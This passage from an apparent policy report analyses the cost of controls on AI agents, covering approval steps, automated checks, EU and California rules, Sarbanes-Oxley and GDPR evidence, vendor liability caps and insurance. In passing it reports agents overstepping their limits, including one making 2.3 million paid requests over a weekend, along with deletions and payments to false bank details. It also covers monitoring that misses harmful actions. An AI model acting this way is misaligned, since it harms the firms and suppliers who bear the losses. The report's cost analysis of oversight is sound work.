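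Approving each action is impractical when the harm comes from many small actions. One of the $47,000 bills in Cyera's collection came from an agent that made 2.3 million requests to a paid service over a weekend. Reviewing each request for one minute would have taken a person about 38,000 hours and cost $3.45 million. A $1,000 spending limit would have stopped the agent early, and a person would only have had to decide whether it should continue.

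The cases therefore support the claim that one failure can cost more than years of controls, but they give much less support to requiring approval for every action. The most expensive failures happened too quickly for a person to review each action, and at Bybit a person approved the harmful step.

The reported cases are also mostly deletions and outages, where a company can often restore what it lost. The manufacturer's payments are different, because once the money has left, there is no equivalent of delayed deletion to recover it. The company can instead hold any payment to a changed bank account for 48 hours, which leaves time to check the change with the supplier.

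## What earlier rules cost small firms and innovation

A 48-hour hold on changed bank accounts costs small and large firms about the same per payment, but the fixed costs of written rules, logs and audits are a greater burden for small firms.

Suppose set-up and audit cost $60,000 a year, and a person reviews 10% of the agent's actions at $1.50 per review. Review then adds an average of $0.15 to the cost of each action, whatever the size of the firm.

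| Agent actions a year | Fixed cost per action | Review cost per action | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $3.00 | $0.15 | $3.15 |
| 120,000 (the manufacturer) | $0.50 | $0.15 | $0.65 |
| 2 million | $0.03 | $0.15 | $0.18 |

The smallest firm pays 17.5 times as much per action as the largest. Automation can widen this gap. If an automated check cut human review to 1% of actions and cost nothing to run, the smallest firm would still pay about $3.02 per action, while the largest would pay less than $0.05. A ready-made package that cut the fixed cost to $6,000 would help the smallest firm far more, reducing its total cost per action to $0.45.

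Fixed costs can also make a set of controls more expensive than the losses it prevents. If one in five of the smallest firm's actions is a payment with an expected loss of $5.00, the firm can expect to lose $20,000 a year on its 4,000 payments without controls. Controls that cost $63,000 would not be worth buying even if they stopped every theft. If no law required the audit, the owner could instead review every payment for $6,000.

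### What the EU's AI rules might cost

The main official estimate of the EU AI Act's compliance costs predates the final law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission, added up the staff time and purchases needed to meet five proposed requirements. For an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, the total was €29,277 a year.

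Human oversight accounts for €7,764 of this, including €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time. At the study's rate of €32 an hour, that pays for 200 hours, or 12,000 one-minute reviews. The manufacturer's agent takes 120,000 actions a year, so those hours would be enough to review one action in ten. Approving every action would cost €64,000 in staff time. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could mean anything from approving each output to having a stop button, which makes its cost very hard to estimate.

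They also reduced the estimate for 2025 by about 36% to allow for learning over time and for the part of the work they expected firms to do even without a law. But they left out the cost of outside legal advice, which small firms are more likely to need.

The dispute over small firms concerns a larger item, the quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. The study estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to Tech Monitor, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, and an EU official called the claim false. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had probably reached its figure by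 adding €330,000 and €71,400.

A firm could pay €400,000, but only in the first year, at the top of the range, and if it had no quality system. Over five years, it would pay an average of €110,000 to €137,400 a year. A firm with ten products could spread most of this cost across them. The study also cites an expert's estimate of €80,000 to €160,000 for set-up at an organisation with 100 employees. €400,000 is therefore a poor estimate of what a typical small firm would pay, but even the lower figures could keep a start-up out of the market. Renda and colleagues say the set-up cost may deter new entrants from developing high-risk systems.

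The think tank's estimate for the whole economy is much weaker. The Center for Data Innovation put the cost to European businesses at €31 billion over five years. CEPS says this estimate probably applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting for that, and for the 36% reduction, gives about €2 billion. Neither figure includes investment that companies would abandon, which could matter more than the compliance costs.

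Most companies that deploy agents would not have to build a quality system for them. If the manufacturer bought a certified tool to screen job applicants, the vendor would maintain the quality system, although it might raise its price to cover the cost.

### Relief under the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It acknowledges that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected".

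The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also makes three changes for smaller firms that develop high-risk systems:

- They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which certification bodies must accept.
- Their quality systems can be in proportion to their size, as long as they keep the rigour needed to meet the other requirements.
- All small and medium-sized firms can meet parts of the quality-system requirement in a simplified way. Previously, only microenterprises could.

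The last change excludes firms with partner or linked enterprises, so a start-up may not qualify if a large company owns a substantial stake in it. It also excludes small mid-caps, the slightly larger firms that receive some of the other relief. The Commission still has to write guidelines on which parts firms may simplify, so nobody can say how much of the €193,000 to €330,000 they will save.

When the Commission proposed the changes, it expected simpler requirements for smaller firms to save at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives a figure of up to €1.34 billion a year, but that figure covers the whole digital package, including changes to data and cybersecurity rules.

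Small developers and critics of the Act disagree about how much has changed. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) says the amendments address several of its members' concerns but leave gaps. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only give Brussels more time. That criticism seems fair for now, since the main duties remain and the most valuable relief depends on guidelines that do not exist yet.

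The European Commission accepts that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for people's rights, but considers this proportionate because the original date might have made compliance extremely costly or impossible.

The timetable may also favour established vendors. A type of system already on the market when the rules start can generally stay there without complying until its design changes significantly. A start-up that launches a rival a month later has to comply from the first day. Agent vendors may soon lose this advantage because they often replace the underlying model, but that depends on which changes count as significant.

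### California's exemption for human decisions

The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems, while California exempts decisions in which a person is genuinely involved. Under rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire, must tell them about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These requirements start on 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

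*Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, a guide by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, explains that the rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Having a person click "approve" is not enough to avoid them. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools that "facilitated" decisions, according to another law firm, Coblentz, so adding a reviewer would have done less to reduce a firm's duties.

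The exemption gives approval a financial benefit that the break-even rule leaves out. Suppose the duties would cost an employer $60,000 a year, and a proper review of one job application takes five minutes and costs $7.50. Human review is then cheaper below 8,000 applicants a year. An employer with 2,000 applicants would pay $15,000 for review, while one with 20,000 would pay $150,000 and would save money by automating the decision and accepting the duties. Small firms would therefore often save money by keeping a person in charge, because they pay only for the reviews they do.

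The firm might still need a risk assessment for another reason. For example, IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* lists processing sensitive personal information as a separate reason. The exemption also does not affect the manufacturer's invoice agent, which pays suppliers and makes no significant decisions about consumers or workers.

Narrowing California's privacy rules cut the official cost estimate roughly in half. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the ten-year estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Both totals cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so they do not show how much the rules on automated decisions cost. According to IAPP, the agency's director expects the benefits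 to be much larger than the costs.

Much of the cost falls in the first year. According to the National Law Review, the revision was expected to cut businesses' first-year costs by $2.25 billion, or 64%. That implies a remaining first-year cost of about $1.3 billion, roughly a quarter of the ten-year total.

California also gives smaller firms more time to complete the audits. Businesses with more than $100 million in revenue have until April 2028, and those with less than $50 million have until April 2030. By then, auditors will have more experience and may charge less.

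### The cost of audited controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

All these figures are forecasts. Natural experiments, in which a date or an arbitrary line separates otherwise similar firms, provide better evidence of what a rule costs once it applies.

The closest precedent for agent approval is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The section requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, including payment approvals. Many larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to examine those controls.

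From late 2004, section 404 applied to US companies whose publicly held shares were worth at least $75 million, while smaller companies had several more years to comply. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below that threshold. They should have been similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference at the threshold was probably due to the rule. Because some companies may have kept their value down to avoid the rule, Iliev also used their value in 2002, before they knew what the threshold would be.

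Audit fees roughly doubled for companies that had to comply. These companies also reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests the controls changed their accounts. On balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies, so investors seem to have thought the costs exceeded the benefits.

The $75 million threshold also held back companies that did not have to comply, an effect that audit fees do not measure. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that companies below the threshold invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which helped them stay small.

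Costs since then look smaller. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act: Compliance Costs Are Higher for Larger Companies but More Burdensome for Smaller Ones*, a 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year companies lost their exemption from the outside audit of controls. Companies usually lose the exemption because they have grown, which would raise their fees anyway. The increase also leaves out the cost of assessing their own controls, which they were already doing, so it does not measure the full cost of section 404.

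There is also evidence that small companies lose money by avoiding the audit. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated that these companies lost $719 million in earnings, or about $1.85 for every dollar saved, because they left weak controls unrepaired. The estimate depends on how many companies had serious weaknesses they did not report, which is hard to know.

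Investors seem to value better controls. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (2009) that shareholders changed the return they required by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after auditors confirmed a change in the quality of a company's controls. For a company with $75 million in equity, one percentage point is worth $750,000 a year, more than three times the median increase in audit fees that GAO found. However, a company that repairs its controls may be improving in other ways too.

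These results support good controls more clearly than they support requiring an audit of them. The costs Iliev and GAO measured were auditors' fees, which a private company that sets its own approval steps does not have to pay. The manufacturer could fix a weak payment process and keep most of the benefit without hiring anyone to certify it. But Ge, Koester and McVay's results suggest that some managers do not look for weaknesses until an auditor does.

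### Lost apps and smaller profits under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and applied to firms of almost every size. Surveys collected by Renda and colleagues suggest that the cost did not rise in proportion to firm size. In an Irish survey, nine in ten small and medium-sized firms spent €5,000 to prepare, while more than four in ten larger firms spent more than €20,000. A firm with 10 employees that spent €5,000 would have spent €500 per employee, while a firm with 200 employees that spent €20,000 would have spent €100.

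Even small fixed costs can drive many products off the market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half after the law took effect.

Many of these apps probably had few users. If a hobbyist's app earns €200 a year and compliance costs €300, the hobbyist will withdraw it and few people will notice. The new apps that were never released matter more, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones would have become popular. The researchers used an economic model to estimate that the law would eventually reduce app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. They had no identical store outside the law's reach for comparison, so part of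 the decline may have had other causes. The estimate also leaves out the value of better privacy.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), by Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, has a better comparison group. The researchers compared firms more exposed to EU customers with less exposed firms in other countries and industries. Exposure to the law reduced profits by about 8% and sales by 2%. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average firm, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

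Small vendors also lost customers. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology vendors used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors and were more likely to drop small ones. This made the vendor market 17% more concentrated. Most of the change disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Early measurements can therefore overstate a rule's lasting effects.

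The GDPR is a less direct precedent than section 404, because it restricts how companies use data and does not generally require them to get approval before acting. The fall in new apps is still relevant to companies that require a full assessment for each new agent. If the assessment costs $5,000, an employee will probably not propose an agent that saves $3,000 a year, even if it only sorts invoices and could do no serious harm. A short form for agents that cannot pay anyone or delete anything would preserve more of these small projects than faster approval of individual payments.

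### Firms that stay small to avoid a rule

Exempting small firms solves part of the fixed-cost problem, but it gives them a reason not to grow. French companies must follow many more labour rules once they reach 50 employees, including duties to consult staff. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses records of French firms to study how this threshold affects innovation, measured mainly by patents.

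Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share of innovating firms drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below that threshold also responded less to growth in demand for their products, as measured by changes in their export markets. A successful new product might force such a firm to hire more people and cross the threshold, so it has less reason to develop one.

The three economists used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5% to 6%. The loss was mostly in small improvements, and major inventions were largely unaffected. A firm with a breakthrough expects to grow far beyond 50 employees and will accept the extra rules.

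The drop at the threshold is stronger evidence than the economy-wide estimate, which depends on the model. Neither result shows how much an approval step would reduce innovation. Labour rules affect the cost of employing people throughout the firm, whereas the manufacturer can add approval for one type of payment and remove it a month later.

The Digital Omnibus has a similar problem. The EU extended relief to small mid-caps partly to avoid a sudden increase in duties for growing firms. Besides the limit of 750 employees, these firms must have turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million, according to Mondaq. With the extension, some of the added duties start at a size that fewer firms reach. But a developer that outgrows the medium-sized category, which ends at 250 employees, will still lose the simplified quality system.

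### Medium-sized firms may carry the largest burden

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, uses data on workers' occupations and tasks from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that went to compliance work. The average was 1.34%. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell.

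The burden peaks among mid-sized firms, and exemptions for small firms are a likely reason. A growing firm loses those exemptions before it is large enough to spread the fixed costs. If every rule had a large fixed cost and applied equally to all firms, the smallest firms should have had the highest share.

The method probably understates the burden on the smallest firms. It counts employees' wages, so it leaves out fees for outside lawyers and auditors and may miss much of the time owners spend on compliance. It also cannot include firms that never opened because of the rules. Even so, the study is good evidence that small firms do not always pay the most under existing regulation.

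A requirement with no exemptions, by contrast, would burden small firms far more relative to their size. If the average wage is $60,000, the $60,000 of set-up and audit in the opening example would equal 10% of the wage bill at a firm with 10 employees and 0.2% at one with 500. The small developers who complain about fixed costs are therefore right about such a requirement, even though few firms name regulation as their main reason for not using AI.

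A firm's headcount is also a poor measure of what its agent can do. A firm with 10 people may run an agent that can send $5 million, while a firm with 600 may run one that can only sort invoices. ACT has asked for stricter requirements only for agents with more power to act, which would fit the risk better than an exemption based on headcount. Firms would still try to stay below the threshold, for example by capping the payments their agents can make. But such a cap would reduce the loss that the rule is meant to prevent, whereas a firm that stops hiring at 49 people gives up growth.

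## Who pays: vendors, companies, workers, customers and insurers

Keeping agents safe involves four separate costs. Whoever first pays for a control may later recover the money from someone else.

| Bill | Who usually pays first | How they may pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Building the controls | The vendor for built-in features, the deploying company for set-up | Subscription fees, product prices |
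| Running automated checks | Either one, depending on how the vendor charges | Subscription fees, usage limits |
| Human review time | The deploying company | Product prices, heavier workloads, slower payments to suppliers |
| Losses that get through | Whoever suffers the harm | Lawsuits, contract terms, insurance |

### How much of a cost gets passed on

Suppose every manufacturer in a competitive market has to spend an extra $1.50 per order on review. The customers' share of that cost is roughly

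S / (S + D)

where S is the percentage by which manufacturers increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and D is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. If S is 2 and D is 1, customers pay two thirds, or $1.00 per order. The side that finds it harder to go elsewhere pays more.

If only one manufacturer adopts strict approval, it can pass on much less of the cost, because its competitors don't have that cost. Fixed costs are also harder to pass on. A $60,000 audit does not change the cost of filling one more order, so a firm that already charges its most profitable price has no reason to raise it. The owners bear the cost unless it drives some firms out of the market and the rest can then charge more.

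A company can also shift costs to its suppliers without changing any price. If approval delays a $5,000 payment by two days and the supplier borrows at 8% a year, the delay costs the supplier about $2.19, while the company spends $1.50 on the review.

### Who pays for automated checks

When Anthropic introduced the automated check in Claude Code, it warned customers that the check might slightly increase their costs and their use of tokens, the pieces of text by which vendors meter AI models. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also mentioned slower tool calls. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the check. It planned to extend this within about a month to Enterprise customers and to customers using its models through its programming interface (API) or a cloud provider.

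By late November, Anthropic had carried out only part of this plan. According to its *Permission modes*, interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan and provider. But separate calls to the checking model still count towards token usage on Enterprise, API and cloud accounts. Many sessions avoid these calls because Anthropic's server can now review actions as part of the main model's work, probably at no separate charge. If a company's network software removes the review request, Claude Code goes back to separate calls, so two enterprise customers on the same plan could pay different amounts.

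The amounts are probably small. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, a check that processes 10,000 tokens costs three cents. Checking all 120,000 actions the invoice agent takes in a year would cost $3,600, compared with $180,000 for one-minute human reviews.

When the vendor stops charging for the check, someone still pays for it. Under a flat monthly fee, users whose agents take few actions help pay for the checks of those whose agents take thousands. The advantage is that nobody can save money by switching the check off. Anthropic may also benefit, because metered customers pay for the extra work their agents do without interruptions.

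More thorough automated reviews can cost as much as a review by a person. Anthropic's *Code review* describes a service in which several agents look for errors in a proposed code change but leave the approval to people. When the service launched in March 2026, Anthropic put the average price at $15 to $25 a review, which is equivalent to 10 to 17 minutes of a reviewer's time at $90 an hour.

### Who pays for building the controls

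A company that deploys agents can buy many of its controls. Microsoft's Agent 365, on sale since May 2026, keeps an inventory of a company's agents, restricts their access and looks for threats. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) lists it at $15 per user per month, or as part of Microsoft 365 E7, a $99 bundle that also includes office software, the Copilot assistant and other security tools.

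| Yearly list price if every employee has a licence | 50 employees | 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 alone | $9,000 | $900,000 |
| Agent 365 with security add-ons for small firms | $18,000 | Does not apply |
| Microsoft 365 E7 | $59,400 | $5.94 million |

Agent 365 costs the same per employee for both firms, but the small firm may have more to buy. It needs a Business Premium subscription and security add-ons, which Microsoft bundles for another $15 per user per month. Upgrading 50 people from Business Standard to Business Premium would add $4,800 a year at Microsoft's July 2026 prices. The large firm needs an E5 subscription, which it may already have.

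Most firms could license fewer people. Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) requires a licence for anyone who lets an agent use their access, and for the owner, sponsor or manager of an agent with its own access. If one accountant is responsible for the invoice agent, the firm needs one licence for it, which costs $180 a year. Microsoft recommends licensing everyone who interacts with agents, but admits that companies have trouble identifying them. Every Microsoft cloud customer gets some controls at no extra charge, including an inventory, audit logs and the ability to block an agent.

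Per-user prices burden small firms less than a fixed audit fee does, but promotions can favour larger buyers. Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits to Put Copilot* (2026) describes an offer open only to companies that buy at least 300 E7 licences. The $7,500 in credits is about 2% of the $356,400 yearly list price for 300 licences.

Microsoft could start charging for Agent 365 by use. In July, it said there were no usage-based charges "yet". By November, companies had registered more than 50 million agents, according to Microsoft (2026). An additional agent brings in no licence revenue if its owner already has a licence, but Microsoft still has to monitor it. Microsoft already charges by use for isolation, at $0.40 an hour for a virtual machine, or about $3,500 a year for one that runs continuously.

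These prices don't include the deploying company's own work. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If configuration takes four hours a month at $90 an hour, the company spends $4,320 a year on it, far more than the accountant's $180 licence.

### Who pays for reviewers' time

The company that deploys an agent pays the reviewers' wages. Mixus, which sells software for adding human approval to agents, says people typically need to review only 5% to 10% of decisions. For the invoice agent, that would be 6,000 to 12,000 actions a year, which would cost $9,000 to $18,000 to review. Mixus gives no data for this range, and it has an interest in making approval look affordable.

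The total cost of review could still grow quickly. According to VentureBeat, Mixus predicts the use of agents may grow 1,000-fold by 2030 while each reviewer becomes 50 times more efficient. If the share of work that needs review stayed the same, companies would need 20 times as many hours of review.

Workers do some of the reviewing unpaid if it is added to their existing duties. If a salaried accountant has to spend ten extra hours a month on approvals, and the employer neither raises the salary nor removes other work, the accountant gives the company $900 worth of time each month. The company's accounts show no review cost, and the extra hours tire the accountant. The employer can continue this for longer if the accountant has few other job options.

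Reviewers may also take the blame for an agent's mistakes. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person held responsible for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. An employer normally has to compensate outsiders harmed by an employee's careless approval, but it can still dismiss the employee. Dismissal would be hard to justify if, as in Anthropic's study, most people miss most of the harmful actions they are shown.

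### How contracts allocate losses

When a company pays a thief who posed as its supplier, it often still owes the supplier. US courts have sometimes asked which of the two could more easily have prevented the fraud. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a buyer received conflicting payment instructions and sent about $570,000 to a thief without phoning the seller. A federal court in Florida ruled that the buyer had to bear the loss. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), hackers had broken into the seller's email, and the buyer sent them about $736,000. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on how much each side's carelessness had contributed to the loss.

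Neither case involved an AI agent, but if the manufacturer's invoice agent accepted false bank details, the manufacturer would be in the same position as the buyer. It might then try to recover the money from the agent's vendor.

A manufacturer that loses money because of an agent's mistake would probably not recover much from the vendor. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 generally capped liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also excluded indirect losses, such as lost profits. If the manufacturer pays the vendor $20,000 a year, it could recover at most $20,000 under such a cap, which is 40% of a $50,000 loss or 0.4% of a $5 million one. The manufacturer would also have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the terms include a warning that the model can make mistakes.

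Both vendors also offered an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims against the customer, mainly claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property. A supplier's demand for an unpaid invoice would not normally qualify. A large company may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard ones.

### Claims by customers and other outsiders

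A liability cap generally binds only the parties to the contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. This was wrong, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

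The decision, which does not bind other courts, rests on the principle that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It did not settle whether an airline could recover the money from its chatbot's supplier.

Most customers would not sue over C$650, the fare difference that Moffatt recovered. If one in 100 misled customers made a successful claim, the airline would pay an average of C$6.50 per mistake in refunds, and the other 99 customers would bear their own losses. Legal liability may therefore not give a company enough reason to pay for better checks when each loss is small.

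California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, similarly prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame another party. Neither the manufacturer nor its vendor can therefore use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but the law has no rule for dividing the loss between them.

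The EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts more of the cost on vendors. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the producer was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Producers cannot limit this liability by contract.

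Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data, so the manufacturer could not use it to recover a stolen payment. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for business and data used for professional purposes. Someone whose family photos were erased by an agent could claim the cost of recovering them. PocketOS's rental firms could not have claimed for their lost bookings. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, so national law still governs most of these losses.

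### How insurers treat agents

Many older insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover an agent's mistake even though the insurer did not price that risk. Some insurers have started to exclude the risk. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

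The manufacturer's crime policy matters more than its general liability policy, which mostly covers injuries and damaged property. Crime policies often cover payments made by a deceived employee, but usually up to a lower limit. Some insurers require staff to confirm changed bank details by phone. The manufacturer should check whether its policy treats a deceived agent as a deceived employee, because unclear wording could leave it uninsured for such payments.

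Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits against its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. In February 2026, ElevenLabs announced insurance based on that standard for its voice agents.

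An insurer can make good controls profitable for the company that buys them. Without review, the manufacturer can expect to lose $120,000 a year on its 24,000 payments. An insurer that covered these losses in full and added 40% for its own costs and profit would charge $168,000 a year.

| Control | Expected loss | Premium | Yearly review cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $120,000 | $168,000 | $0 | $168,000 |
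| Reviewer who catches 90% | $12,000 | $16,800 | $36,000 | $52,800 |
| Reviewer who catches 13.6% | $103,680 | about $145,200 | $36,000 | about $181,200 |

If premiums accurately reflected risk, the manufacturer would hire the good reviewer and avoid the weak one. But an insurer that only asks whether an approval step exists would charge the same premium for both. It would lose money on companies with weak reviewers, and the premium would give those companies no reason to improve them. Insurers could avoid both problems by basing discounts on how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

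Insurers find AI risks difficult to price because they have few reliable loss records and one fault can affect many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million to $500 million at one company. He was more worried about a failure at an AI provider causing thousands of claims at once. Fires at separate factories are mostly independent, but 10,000 companies may use the same model and so be exposed to the same fault.

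### Which party should bear the loss

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". This encourages that party to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff (1972) refined the test, placing the cost on the party best able to compare the cost of precautions with the harm they would prevent and act on the result.

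The vendor is usually best placed to prevent faults in the model. Suppose a better defence against prompt injection costs $1 million a year and saves each of 10,000 customers $500. The total saving is $5 million, but no single customer would pay $1 million to save $500. A manufacturer that deploys an agent is better placed than the vendor to catch a false change to a supplier's bank details, because it can phone the supplier for a few dollars, while the vendor doesn't know the supplier or which payments are unusual. Both can limit excessive permissions, since the vendor chooses the default settings and the deploying company can change them.

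Putting the whole loss on one party weakens the other's reason to be careful. If the vendor paid for every misdirected payment, the manufacturer would have less reason to check by phone. Courts can divide a loss according to how careless each side was, but the experts and lawyers could easily cost more than a $50,000 loss.

The best argument for liability caps between businesses is that the customer can usually judge the risk better than the vendor. A vendor that charges every customer $20,000 a year cannot easily tell which customers use its agent to sort invoices and which use it to send millions of dollars. If it had to cover all their losses, it would raise the price for everyone, and careful customers would subsidise careless ones. A manufacturer that uses the agent knows how much the agent can pay out and can buy insurance to match. The argument is weaker for small firms that do not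 understand the risk, and it does not apply to outsiders who never agreed to the cap.

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining were free, the parties would arrange the cheapest precaution no matter who was legally liable for the loss. The manufacturer could, for example, pay its vendor to add a 48-hour hold. In practice, thousands of small customers cannot each negotiate a new feature, and the supplier has no contract with the vendor.

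Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a small company has $200,000 in assets and its agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing others a $5 million loss. A control that costs $2,000 a year would remove the risk.

| | Most it could have to pay | Its expected payment per year | Buys the $2,000 control? |
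|---|---|---|---|
| Small company with $200,000 in assets | $200,000 | $200 | No |
| Company that can pay in full | $5 million | $5,000 | Yes |
| Large vendor with a $20,000 liability cap | $20,000 | $20 | No |

The control is worth buying for society as a whole because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm, but the small company would save only $200. The company would need at least $2 million in assets for the control to pay for itself. A liability cap has much the same effect on a rich vendor for losses to the customer who signed the contract, but it does not protect the vendor from claims by outsiders who can sue it directly.

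The calculation leaves out some reasons to be careful. The owner of a small company may fear losing a business that took 20 years to build, and a vendor that caused many such losses would lose customers. Both may buy the control anyway. The vendor has less reason to worry about its reputation when nobody can tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused the loss.

A law could require the small company to carry $5 million of insurance. With the same 40% addition, an insurer that could see whether the company used the control would charge about $7,000 without it and very little with it, so the company would spend the $2,000 on the control. If the insurer couldn't see this, it would charge the same premium either way, and the company would again save nothing by being careful.

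Compulsory insurance could also bring back the problem of fixed costs. An insurer that has to inspect each agent may charge a minimum premium, say $5,000, even for an agent that can only sort invoices. ACT's idea of applying stricter rules only to more powerful agents would spare most small users that expense.
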